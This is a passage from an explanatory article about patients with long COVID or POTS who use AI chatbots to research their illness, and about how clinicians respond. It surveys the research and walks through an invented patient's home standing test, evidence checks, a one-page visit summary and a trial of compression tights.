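The tweets show what patients complained about, but not how often doctors dismissed them or whether the doctors were wrong. Patients have more reason to post after a bad appointment than after a good one. Ammari also notes that Twitter overrepresents English speakers and that the sickest patients may be unable to post.

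The argument from epistemic injustice is most convincing for things that patients observe directly. A woman who crashes two days after every long walk is the best witness to those crashes, and a doctor who ignores them because her blood tests are normal is discarding evidence. But her experience gives her no special knowledge of whether mast cells cause the crashes, so a doctor who listens, does the right tests and still disagrees with her about the cause has not necessarily treated her unjustly.

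### Doubt about the treatment

A doctor can be certain that a patient has POTS and still refuse to prescribe a drug her chatbot suggests, such as ivabradine. In the largest trial of ivabradine for POTS, symptoms improved about as much on placebo as on the drug. Doctors have also seen many plausible treatments fail, and the prescribing doctor is responsible if the drug causes harm. Refusing may be the careful choice even when they have nothing better to offer.

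Clinicians also struggle when they have no better treatment to offer. Nguyen, Ski and colleagues (2025), in *Health and social service provider perspectives on challenges, approaches, and recommendations*, interviewed 20 Canadians who worked with long COVID patients in 2023. The interviewees knew of no established best practice, so they relied on what patients told them and on research into POTS and ME/CFS. Many felt frustrated, overwhelmed and sometimes helpless. One felt they were "not doing enough", while knowing that gaps in research were to blame. Only three were medical doctors, and all 20 had volunteered to talk about long COVID, so they were probably more sympathetic than most clinicians. Several urged colleagues to take the illness seriously, even though they were unsure how to treat it.

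Clinicians borrow treatments from other illnesses, and patients can argue that they do something similar with a chatbot when they start from their symptoms, look at related illnesses and pick something to try. Clinicians' training and experience with other patients give them a real advantage, but they can't reasonably demand a large trial for every idea a patient brings while they borrow treatments themselves.

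Patients have also been ahead of official advice before. On Twitter, people with ME/CFS taught newcomers with long COVID about pacing and warned them that "just exercise more" could cause a severe relapse. Some of these warnings presumably came before October 2021, when NICE stopped recommending graded exercise. Such warnings still seem useful. In the Canadian interviews, clinicians called pacing essential but also described plans that slowly raise a patient's activity, and some recommended regular exercise. If a plan uses fixed steps, a patient with post-exertional malaise (PEM) who brings NICE's advice to the appointment may be better informed on this point than the clinician.

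But the same kinds of networks can spread bad advice, as some long COVID groups did with ivermectin. Patients' experience is a good reason to look for harms that trials have missed, but it is much weaker evidence that a drug works, since many people improve on placebo. Doctors should also ask for more evidence when a treatment is riskier. Weak evidence is a more serious objection to ivabradine, which can slow the heart too much, than to compression stockings.

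### Doubt about the AI source

Patient Care Online cites an evaluation of 21 language models in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that they were worst at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Every model failed at this more than 80% of the time. But in the Oxford experiment, three older models working alone named at least one relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The *JAMA Network Open* evaluation probably used a much stricter definition of success, such as a complete list, so its failure rate doesn't mean that four in five suggestions are wrong.

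A better reason for doubt is that the doctor usually sees the chatbot's conclusion without the conversation that led to it. She doesn't know which symptoms the patient mentioned, whether the patient asked "Could this be POTS?", or how many other answers the patient rejected. Adam Rodman, an internist who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital's education centre, adds that a doctor can read the medical record and see whether the patient looks scared. He made these comments in *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, an article by the appointment booking company Zocdoc.

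Developers' design choices can also affect a chatbot's advice. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of six models, the share of mentions in which a model recommended a medication without caution ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between developers, and that companies have made their models cautious about drugs partly to avoid legal trouble. The range somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the researchers counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations, and GPT-4o used them often. Still, a patient who reads a chatbot's warning about a drug can't easily tell how much of it comes from the evidence.

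Patients can reply that a suggestion may be right whatever its source. If a woman's heart races whenever she stands up, a ten-minute standing test makes sense even if ChatGPT suggested it first. Doctors use AI too, as Rodman tells his patients. Doubt about the source is therefore a reason to check a claim rather than reject it. But doctors have little time to check claims in most appointments, and a fluent three-page printout takes much longer to check than to produce.

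### How clinicians say they respond

In a February 2026 survey of 1,000 healthcare providers, 77% felt positive about patients using AI, and 60% preferred it to Google. Zocdoc paid the polling firm Censuswide to run the survey. Over the previous year, 85% of the providers had seen more patients who had consulted AI, and about three-quarters said these patients asked more thoughtful questions. But 83% said they had to correct misinformation from AI, and 63% said that patients' AI use lengthened appointments.

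Zocdoc earns money when people book appointments, so it benefits from the message that AI and doctors go well together. Responses were less enthusiastic in a survey by another company, Tebra, which sells software to medical practices. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*, 56% of providers in Tebra's survey saw ChatGPT as a useful way to learn about diagnoses, and 32% thought patients should use it only under a physician's guidance.

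An independent survey of 393 physicians from Saudi Arabia, *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026), found more mixed feelings. Two-thirds of the physicians had met patients who used AI to look up health information. Just over half (56.2%) thought AI tools empower patients, but only 40.5% reported a good effect on the doctor-patient relationship, and 78.4% saw risks in self-diagnosis. Most of those who had met such patients said consultations took longer. The researchers recruited physicians through social media and asked them to pass the questionnaire on, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

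Patients' own reports are fairly encouraging. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 people who had discussed AI information about symptoms with a doctor reported how the doctor reacted. Most (58.2%) chose an answer along the lines of "let's review this together", and 24.4% described a neutral reaction. Only 5.7% said the doctor was dismissive, and 2.7% said defensive. However, people who expect a bad reaction may never mention AI to their doctor, and these figures would not include them.

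None of these surveys reports separate results for long COVID or POTS. Doctors may find it easier to review an AI answer with a patient when it concerns a sore knee than an illness they already doubt. In August 2026, Becker's Hospital Review summarised newspaper interviews with frustrated clinicians under a headline that included the question "Then why are you here?" A patient who has waited two years for an appointment would probably be upset by that question.

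### Why patients keep quiet

In the Zocdoc survey, 23% of patients said they had hidden their AI use from a doctor, and another 24% said they would. Among Gen Z, 77% had hidden it or would. The main reasons were fear that the doctor would judge them (39%), disapprove (38%) or dismiss them (31%). Rodman says patients more often attribute what they learned from AI to another source, probably because they worry about offending him.

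The 23% who hid their AI use were probably 23% of AI users, not of all adults surveyed. Only 26% of the adults had ever asked AI a health question, so if 23% of all adults had hidden their use, nearly nine in ten users would have done so. If the figure covers only users, it represents about 6% of the adults surveyed, or roughly 70 people.

*Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, reports a much higher rate of nondisclosure. Of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 428 (82.5%) answered "no" when asked whether they had told a physician. The researchers warn against treating this as the share of patients who conceal AI use, because they didn't confirm that the people had gone on to see a doctor, or that the answers about using AI and about telling a physician referred to the same occasion. Patients who said nothing also weren't necessarily hiding their AI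 use, since the doctor may never have asked. Almost 72% of all respondents thought doctors should ask.

Not telling a doctor about AI use can be a reasonable precaution for people with a contested illness. A woman whose doctors have blamed anxiety may expect the next doctor to doubt her more if she mentions ChatGPT. The doctor may take the same idea more seriously if she presents it as her own, but then can't correct a mistake in the AI's answer or find out what else it recommended she take.

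### The study of offended advisers

In May 2026 some news reports suggested that patients were right to worry about offending their doctors. In *'It feels like a slap in the face'*, an article on the technology site TechRadar, Udinmwen told readers to "never fact-check your doctor with ChatGPT" for this reason, but the study behind the article was not about doctors.

*Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four role-play experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with about 180 to 300 adults. Participants in the first had experience advising clients. In the other three, members of the public imagined working in fields such as travel, finance or nutrition. Participants read that a client who had received their advice had also consulted either an AI system or another human adviser, then rated how motivated they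 felt to keep working with the client.

Advisers were less motivated when the client had consulted AI rather than another person, and they rated AI users as less competent and less warm. This was true even when the client had used AI only for background information. Spassova thinks advisers feel insulted because using AI for a second opinion puts them in the same category as a machine they consider inferior. Neither Setionago nor Monash University's own account in *Revealed* gives effect sizes, so it is unclear whether an offended adviser would do much less for a client.

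In one scenario especially unlike a medical appointment, participants imagined spending an hour advising a client on a trip to North America, which the client then booked through an AI travel agent. The adviser in that scenario loses a sale, whereas a doctor keeps a patient who checks a diagnosis with ChatGPT and comes back. Spassova advises clients not to tell their advisers about AI for now. That may be sensible for someone booking a holiday, but a doctor who doesn't know what a patient has read or tried may miss a dangerous drug combination.

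### What happens in the consulting room

Surveys and role-play record what people say they feel or would do. A doctor can sincerely support patients' use of AI and still, perhaps without noticing, interrupt sooner, skip an examination or write "self-diagnosed from the internet" in the notes. The questions are also often too broad to reveal such behaviour. For example, Zocdoc's 83% includes both doctors who have corrected one AI mistake in a year and doctors who correct three a day.

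*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment to measure doctors' reactions directly. AI-simulated patients would consult between 288 and 960 real physicians who give consultations online. The patients would have identical profiles, but their opening messages would be randomly assigned to mention a diagnosis from AI, a diagnosis from a friend of a friend, or neither. The researchers would then compare how long the physicians hesitate, what they write, and whether they reach the right diagnosis and plan. Including the friend's diagnosis lets them separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of patients who arrive with an answer. The registration gives no results. Because the cases have a known correct diagnosis, the experiment may reveal less about illnesses whose diagnosis doctors dispute.

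The Chinese hospital trial by Chen and colleagues measured what doctors did in 11,666 visits to 117 physicians in June and early July 2025. The hospital offered patients the chatbot before a randomly chosen half of the visits. On average, doctors prescribed a drug in 87% of visits and ordered a diagnostic test in 23%. Offering the chatbot lowered the prescribing rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7 points. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits where they had access, so the effect on those who used it was probably several times larger. Both changes matched the chatbot's advice, which urged caution about drugs and encouraged tests.

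The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, with little or no effect among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Doctors' stated attitudes were therefore consistent with their behaviour, although they answered the questionnaire after the trial, when a month of seeing such patients could have changed their views. The researchers couldn't hear the consultations. They think open doctors probably agreed to patients' requests for tests, but some may have ordered extra tests to protect themselves from complaints.

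Doctors and patients judged the visits differently. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot found them easier to talk to and better at describing symptoms, but less inclined to follow advice. Patients with access were less satisfied and thought communication went less smoothly. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the patient results are uncertain, but a doctor's impression that an appointment went well does not show that the patient agreed.

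The trial involved general outpatients, many of them farmers, and didn't assess whether the extra tests or missing prescriptions were good for them. If doctors elsewhere behave similarly, a chatbot's suggestion of a standing test will help most with doctors who already listen to patients, and least with those who have blamed a racing heart on anxiety.

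## How patients and clinicians can check and use AI research together

Patients, AI systems and clinicians can each do a different part of the research. The patient supplies her history and measurements and decides what matters most to her. The AI finds studies and puts them in order. The clinician judges whether the evidence fits the patient, looks for dangerous combinations, orders tests and prescribes. Researchers have studied parts of this arrangement, but nobody seems to have tested all of it in people with long COVID or POTS.

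### Which parts researchers have studied

Preparing for an appointment is the use with the most evidence. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, people who used a guided chatbot felt better prepared than those who used a plain one. The guided chatbot asked only for what it needed to help with the visit, not for a full medical history. That would suit someone with little energy. In the diary study by Cao and colleagues, patients said chatbots also helped them stick to their main concerns during the appointment and ask the doctor to explain things. Neither study shows that anyone got better treatment as a result.

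*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same use in type 2 diabetes. Twenty-one patients in northern China wrote down 784 questions they remembered asking AI. Seven physicians scored four models' answers to 66 of these questions for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical advice. Answers to factual questions averaged 99 out of 120 points, while answers about taking medicines averaged 88, the lowest of the seven categories. One physician complained that an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, understated the need to stop it before certain scans.

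Patients and physicians both saw AI as useful preparation for a visit, which the researchers call a "pre-visit primer". AI taught patients the vocabulary and helped them work out what to ask. The agreement is encouraging, although the two groups never assessed the same answers and the researchers didn't observe any appointments. Patients said they would follow their doctor if the AI disagreed. Following the doctor is easier with diabetes, which has well-tested drugs, than with an illness the doctor may know little about.

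The rest of the method is mostly expert advice. In Long Covid MD's *The promise—and risks—of using AI for your health*, Jennifer Curtin, RTHM's chief medical officer, says of AI, "Think of it as a study guide… not the teacher."

### From a home test to three suggestions

Ruth, an invented patient, is 31 and has been ill since she had COVID-19 eight months ago. She gets dizzy when she stands, and two days after a long walk she has to stay in bed. One morning she lies down for five minutes, then stands for ten with a chair beside her and her sister in the room. Her heart rate is 72 beats per minute lying down and 108 standing, and her blood pressure stays steady. On two other mornings, standing raises her heart rate by 33 and 37 beats per minute.

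A rise of 36 is above the adult threshold for POTS, but the diagnosis also requires a clinician to rule out other causes. Ruth could ask a chatbot, "Would propranolol help my POTS?", but this assumes the diagnosis and picks the treatment. She asks an open question instead:

> My heart rate goes from 72 lying down to 108 standing, and my blood pressure stays the same. I get dizzy when I stand, and I'm much worse two days after a long walk. What could cause this, what should a doctor rule out, and which treatments have researchers tested in people like me?

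She leaves out her name and date of birth because health privacy law may not cover the chatbot. She includes the delayed crash, a sign of post-exertional malaise (PEM), so that the search might find papers about it. The AI's answer gives POTS as a likely explanation and lists three treatments: propranolol, an exercise programme that gets harder each week, and waist-high compression tights.

Ruth then asks for the best evidence that each treatment doesn't work or could harm her. This request can start a new search and bring up different papers. It differs from telling a model to avoid inaccuracies, which made most of the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's test overstate more. Asking for contrary evidence is sensible, but no one seems to have tested whether it gives patients better answers.

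### Checking the suggestions

Ruth opens the papers the AI cited. Spichak (2026), a journalist who writes for The Sick Times, has published a checklist for reading long COVID trials. Four of its questions are especially useful here:

- Who took part, and how did the researchers define the illness?
- Did people on the treatment improve more than the control group, or did they only improve over time?
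- Was the good result the main outcome, and did the researchers register it before they recruited anyone?
- Was the improvement large enough for a patient to notice?

Ruth also needs to know whether the researchers recorded PEM, which they usually didn't. *Registered interventional trials fail to cover patient-prioritised treatments in Post-COVID condition* (Gabriel, Koster and colleagues, 2026) found 714 registered trials of long COVID treatments, and only 57 (8%) measured PEM. If Ruth ignored the rest, she would have few trials left to read. She can still use trials that didn't measure PEM to judge a treatment's effect on dizziness, but not whether it might set off a crash.

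She drops the exercise programme first. RheumNow describes a 12-week programme for POTS that raised peak oxygen uptake, a measure of fitness, by 3.4 millilitres per kilogram per minute compared with the control group. This gain doesn't show whether anyone became ill two days after a session. For patients with PEM, Blitshteyn prefers pacing and gentle movement to traditional physical therapy.

The AI cited a crossover trial of propranolol by Uppal and colleagues, in which the drug clearly slowed the heart. Only two of the 28 women had long COVID and one had chronic fatigue syndrome, and none of the questionnaires was designed to measure PEM. Among the 14 women who completed one of the symptom surveys, fatigue averaged 7.1 on propranolol and 7.3 on placebo, so the drug may do little for the exhaustion that keeps Ruth in bed.

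The researchers excluded anyone with uncontrolled asthma, which is decisive for Ruth because her asthma has put her in hospital twice. Propranolol can narrow the airways, and *Comparative cohort study of post-acute COVID-19 infection*, a paper on an ivabradine trial, describes this as a common and sometimes life-threatening complication. Ruth drops propranolol too. The trial's abstract doesn't mention asthma, so Ruth or an AI system would have missed this by reading only the abstract.

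That leaves compression, which reduced the rise in heart rate on standing in one POTS trial. There is less evidence for people like Ruth. *Testing a Personalised Dysautonomia Management Protocol in Patients with Orthostatic Intolerance* (2026), a small study of people with ME/CFS or long COVID, notes that clinicians recommend non-drug measures first despite little evidence that they work. But compression tights are low-risk for most people, and Ruth can take them off if they don't help.

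She also compares the list with a current clinical review. RheumNow's summary of the August 2026 JAMA review includes all three kinds of treatment. So the AI's suggestions were normal for POTS, but two of them are wrong for Ruth because of her asthma and crashes.

Summaries written by people also need checking. RheumNow gives the recommended amount of sodium as 10–12 grams a day, which is the amount in 25–30 grams of table salt. The figure is probably for salt, not sodium. Blitshteyn advises at least 7 grams of salt. The full JAMA article requires a subscription, so Ruth may need her doctor to look up the figure.

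### One page with one request

Adam Rodman, the Boston internist, told Zocdoc that patients should bring three prioritised questions and not a list of 20. One request is stricter still, but it suits a 15-minute appointment. Ruth's page reads:

- Main problem: I can't stand long enough to cook a meal.
- Home standing tests: heart rate rose by 36, 33 and 37 beats per minute on three mornings. Blood pressure steady.
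- Crashes: about twice a month, usually two days after a long walk. Each lasts about four days.
- Other diagnoses: asthma, with two hospital stays.
- Medicines: an inhaler, and spironolactone for acne. No supplements.
- AI research: it suggested POTS. I ruled out propranolol because of my asthma and an exercise programme because of the crashes. I'd like to try compression.
- Request: please repeat the standing test.

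Ruth nearly left out the spironolactone because she thinks of it as a skin treatment. A chatbot could help her shorten the page, much as AI helped the patients Goel and colleagues interviewed to organise their thoughts. She should check that the shorter version keeps the asthma and the full list of medicines. She brings the chat and the papers on her phone in case the doctor wants to see them.

### What the clinician does

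The doctor starts by asking whether Ruth has used AI and what she typed. David Fraile-Navarro, an expert quoted by InSight+ (2026), a news site for Australian doctors, tells patients, "Bring me the conversation." Reading it together can show what the patient left out. Ruth, for example, didn't mention any of her medicines in her question.

The doctor notices that Ruth takes spironolactone, which can worsen POTS, according to RheumNow. It makes the kidneys remove salt and water, which most people with POTS need to retain. She advises Ruth to stop taking it, orders blood tests for anaemia and thyroid disease, and books a standing test for three weeks later. The blood tests are normal, and Ruth's heart rate still rises from 73 to 107 in the standing test. If the rise had disappeared, Ruth would not have needed any of the three treatments.

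Checking the claim first also kept the appointment from becoming an argument about chatbots. The AI had suggested that Ruth might have POTS, and the doctor could test for it regardless of what she thought of the source.

With propranolol ruled out, Ruth asks about ivabradine. The doctor declines for now, explaining that symptoms improved about as much on placebo in the largest trial and that Ruth hasn't tried compression yet. The doctor offers to reconsider if compression doesn't help enough. Ruth can check these reasons, and she knows what would change the decision. If the doctor had only said that she didn't trust ChatGPT, Ruth would have learned nothing about ivabradine and might have looked for it elsewhere.

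If the doctor later prescribes ivabradine, she will have to check Ruth's resting heart rate, whether Ruth is or might become pregnant, and what else she takes. Uppal and colleagues didn't allow participants to take several drugs that slow the body's removal of ivabradine, including the antibiotics clarithromycin and erythromycin. Doctors often prescribe these antibiotics for chest infections, so another doctor who didn't know about the ivabradine could easily give one to someone with asthma.

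Most advice to clinicians comes from experience. Mario Elia, a family physician in Ontario, recommends starting by acknowledging the patient's effort (Smith, 2026, *Patients are using AI for health information. Here’s how you can respond*). St Emlyn’s, an emergency medicine blog, cites studies in which reviewing information with patients encouraged them to voice concerns and keep asking questions. Those studies seem to cover internet information in general, but there is no obvious reason the findings wouldn't apply to chatbots.

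### Trying one treatment

Ruth and her doctor agree on a plan for the compression tights before she puts them on:

- Baseline: for one week without the tights, Ruth stands for five minutes each morning and rates her dizziness from 0 to 10. Her average is 6.
- Measure: she wears the tights for two weeks and compares her average dizziness in the second week with the baseline. A fall of at least 2 points will count as a success. She also records her heart rate and any crashes.
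- Review date: they will look at the results at the end of the third week.
- Stopping rule: she takes the tights off if she has pain, numbness or a change in skin colour, and ends the trial if she crashes more often than usual.

The main measure is dizziness because it is what stops Ruth from cooking. Heart rate is easier to measure, but if Ruth measured only that, she might conclude that the tights worked even though she still couldn't stand at the stove.

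She changes nothing else during the three weeks. Uppal and colleagues likewise asked their participants to keep their salt, fluids and exercise the same. If she also started drinking more fluids, she couldn't tell which change had helped. She also has to keep her activity steady, because feeling less dizzy might tempt her to do more, and she could crash and blame the tights.

Ruth's average dizziness falls from 6 to 3.5. Since the tights are cheap and low-risk, she could reasonably keep wearing them without further proof. But she may have been getting better anyway. If the treatment were expensive or risky, it would be worth checking that before she spent years on it.

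### When an N-of-1 trial helps and when it misleads

An N-of-1 trial tests a treatment in one person by switching it on and off several times. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) recommends putting the on and off periods in random order, hiding from the patient which period they are in where possible, and choosing the measure, stopping criteria and analysis in advance. More than 2,000 patients have taken part in published N-of-1 trials.

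Ruth could test the tights over six pairs of days, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which of the two days to wear them. If the tights made no difference, and each pair independently had an even chance of favouring them, all six pairs would favour them one time in 64. With three pairs, the chance would be one in eight, too high to rule out luck.

Compression tights suit this design because they work within minutes and stop working soon after Ruth takes them off. The main weakness is that she knows when she is wearing them, so hope could affect her dizziness ratings, though it is less likely to affect her heart rate.

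De Carvalho and colleagues consider N-of-1 trials most suitable when it is unclear which treatment is better. For someone without asthma, the choice between ivabradine and propranolol is a good example. The two drugs had similar average effects in Uppal and colleagues' trial, but of the 22 people who stated a preference, 13 chose ivabradine and 9 chose propranolol. One participant said propranolol made her feel like she was "trudging through mud".

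That split doesn't prove that the drugs suit different people, because participants would also split about evenly if the drugs felt the same and they chose at random. Each woman took each drug for only one treatment period, so a bad month could have decided her preference. An N-of-1 trial would repeat the comparison and show whether she kept preferring the same drug.

The design works badly when the effects of one period carry over into the next. Suppose Ruth tests a drug for fatigue by taking it for a week and then stopping for a week. She feels well during the first week and goes for a long walk on the last day. Two days later, in the week without the drug, she crashes. Her diary would make it look as if the drug had been preventing crashes, when it may have had no effect on her illness.

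To compare crashes, she would need periods much longer than a crash. Three pairs of four-week periods would take 24 weeks, not counting any breaks between them. It would be hard to keep everything else the same for that long, and she might still have too few crashes. If a crash lasts four days, the four bad scores in her diary record one event and shouldn't be counted as four. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that standard statistical tests assume independent measurements, and can show an effect that doesn't exist when one day's score depends on the last.

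A gradual recovery can also make a drug look effective. If Ruth always took the drug second, she would probably feel better on it even if it did nothing. Randomising the order within each pair helps, but with only two or three pairs, the drug could still come second every time by chance.

Drug trials also need a doctor's supervision. A break between treatments lets the first drug wear off, but it leaves the patient untreated, which *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* warns may compromise her safety. For example, stopping a beta blocker suddenly can make the heart race. Drugs that stay in the body for weeks need such long breaks that the trial becomes impractical. Graded exercise is unsuitable for Ruth for a different reason, since stopping might not undo a relapse.

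### A treatment guide written by patients and clinicians

Ruth and her doctor could save time by starting with the *Long COVID Treatment Guide* (2026), from the Patient-Led Research Collaborative and RTHM. It covers 18 prescription drugs or drug groups, five supplements or over-the-counter medicines, four lifestyle measures and two procedures. Most treatments have a single page with dosing notes, an evidence summary and references. Four people with long COVID founded the collaborative, which does research and campaigns for patients.

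In *A new aid in the doctor's office* (2026), Letícia Soares, who co-leads the collaborative, and Jennifer Curtin describe the guide as a conversation starter for a 15-minute appointment. They especially wanted to help primary care doctors, since more of them now have to treat the illness. The page on beta blockers warns against propranolol and similar drugs for people with asthma, which would have saved Ruth some reading. It also suggests trying other beta blockers when low-dose propranolol doesn't work well, but someone with severe asthma would need a doctor's advice on those too.

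The guide's standard of evidence is low. It focuses on treatments that at least 20% of people with long COVID had rated as moderately or very helpful in a survey of more than 3,900 people with long COVID or ME/CFS. Of the 100 people with long COVID who had tried ivabradine, 49% gave it one of those ratings. For midodrine, the figure was 13 of 49 people (26.5%). The survey had no placebo group, so it is impossible to tell how many would have reported as much improvement on placebo.

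The guide is also already out of date in places, because it covers evidence only up to November 2025. It describes ivabradine as "often better than beta blockers", but in May 2026 Uppal and colleagues found no significant difference between ivabradine and the beta blocker propranolol in heart rate or in most symptom scores. The page on low-dose naltrexone lists a Canadian trial as under way, and the drug has since done no better than placebo in a Canadian trial. In The POTScast's *The Long COVID Treatment Guide with Jen Curtin, MD and Charlie McCone* (2026), Curtin predicted that the guide would be outdated within another six to 12 months.

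RTHM also has a commercial interest in the guide's contents because it sells prescriptions. For ketotifen, an allergy drug, the guide cites the company's own customers, 42.4% of whom renewed their prescription and reported a benefit. The conflict of interest and the lack of a comparison group are both reasons to give that figure little weight.

A member of the patient forum Science for ME complained in *Long COVID Treatment Guide (Patient-Led Research Collaborative & RTHM)* that the treatments were "presented as if they may be helpful". *Candidate treatments for long COVID* is more cautious than the guide and concludes that there is too little direct evidence for clinical recommendations. Soares and Curtin reply that patients need help now, and that people with migraine also have to try several drugs, even though the FDA has approved more than 30 treatments for it. But approved migraine drugs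 have generally done better than a placebo in trials, so they work for some people, while the drugs in the guide may not work for anyone.

Their argument about waiting for trials is better. Gabriel and colleagues checked 714 registered trials for 29 treatments from patient guidance. That guidance is apparently this guide, which also has 29 entries. Only 51 of the trials tested any of the treatments, and ten treatments had no registered trial. A patient who waits for a trial of one of those ten could wait indefinitely.

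The guide is most useful as a list of options that a patient and doctor can look up together. They still have to check for newer trials, and an AI system with retrieval is well suited to that.

### When no clinician is available

Suppose Ruth has to wait nine months to see a doctor. She can sort her options by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily she could undo it. Nobody has tested this method, but it follows from the risks.

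| Who to involve | What Ruth might do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | Keep a symptom diary, pace her activity, avoid heat and long periods of standing, try compression | Low risk, and she can stop at once |
| A pharmacist | Check all her medicines and supplements together, ask whether any could raise her heart rate, ask before adding salt or an over-the-counter drug | A mistake could harm her, but a pharmacist with the full list can catch many of them |
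| A remote prescriber | Start, stop or change a prescription drug, arrange blood tests and a heart tracing | The drug may need monitoring, and another illness may be causing the symptoms |
| Urgent care | Get help for new chest pain or breathlessness, fainting during effort or with an injury, a swollen and painful leg, sudden weakness or confusion, or a severe allergic reaction | Delay could cause permanent harm or death |

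A person's other illnesses can move an action down the table. Someone with poor circulation or nerve damage in the legs should get advice before trying compression, and someone with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease should get advice before increasing salt or fluids. Even for a standing test, someone who tends to faint should have another person in the room.

In Ruth's case, a pharmacist could notice the spironolactone and suggest she ask a prescriber about it. She could start using compression while she waits. If she became breathless, she should not ask the chatbot whether POTS was the cause. The American Medical Association's *AI chatbots for health* tells patients that these tools are not for medical emergencies.

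A remote prescriber can order tests but can't listen to Ruth's lungs or examine a swollen leg. Ruth should also ask how the company makes its money, because if it sells the drug as well as the consultation, it has a financial incentive to prescribe.

Some patients go much further on their own. Stephen Merryman spent nearly three years largely housebound with long COVID and saw two primary care physicians, seven specialists and two long COVID clinics. He writes that they were all willing to help but had no treatments to offer. In *A Patient’s Perspective on Self-Directed Investigation and Management of Long COVID* (2026), Merryman describes how, while cognitively impaired, he used AI to learn about the research and built software to track new papers. He also ordered laboratory tests and tried treatments aimed mainly at the lining of his blood vessels.

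During five months of tracking in 2026, his level of factor VIII, a clotting protein he used as a sign of blood vessel trouble, fell from 225 to 117, which is within the normal range. His score for daily function rose from 4.52 to 5.59, but the first score dates from April 2024, almost two years before the tracking began, so the improvement can't be credited to those five months. He also had no periods off treatment for comparison. His account is a good example of careful record-keeping and a reasonable source of research ideas, but it is weak evidence that anyone else should try the same treatments.

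### The work this creates

Checking AI research this way takes a lot of effort for people who are ill. If Ruth can read for ten minutes a day, spending 20 minutes on each of four papers would take her eight days, and the effort could make her crash. Patients can also fairly object that they are doing work the health system should do.

She needs to check only the treatment she plans to try next, and a friend can read who the trial excluded. She could also bring a suggestion she hasn't checked and say so. If she can manage only one part, the list of medicines and diagnoses is the one to keep, because it takes a few minutes and revealed the two most important facts in her case. A patient who arrives with no research should still get the standing test.

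In Zocdoc's survey, 60% of healthcare providers said that patients' AI use can also create extra work. Clinicians are likely to encounter AI research often, since 59% of recent users turn to AI before a visit, according to Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026). If four patients a day each need five extra minutes, the doctor loses 20 minutes, which is longer than a 15-minute appointment.

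Keeping the research to a single page helps, and a pharmacist or nurse could go through the medicines before the patient sees the doctor. Some of the work doesn't involve AI, such as Ruth's standing test. It takes five minutes lying down and ten standing up, which fills the entire appointment unless a nurse can do it.
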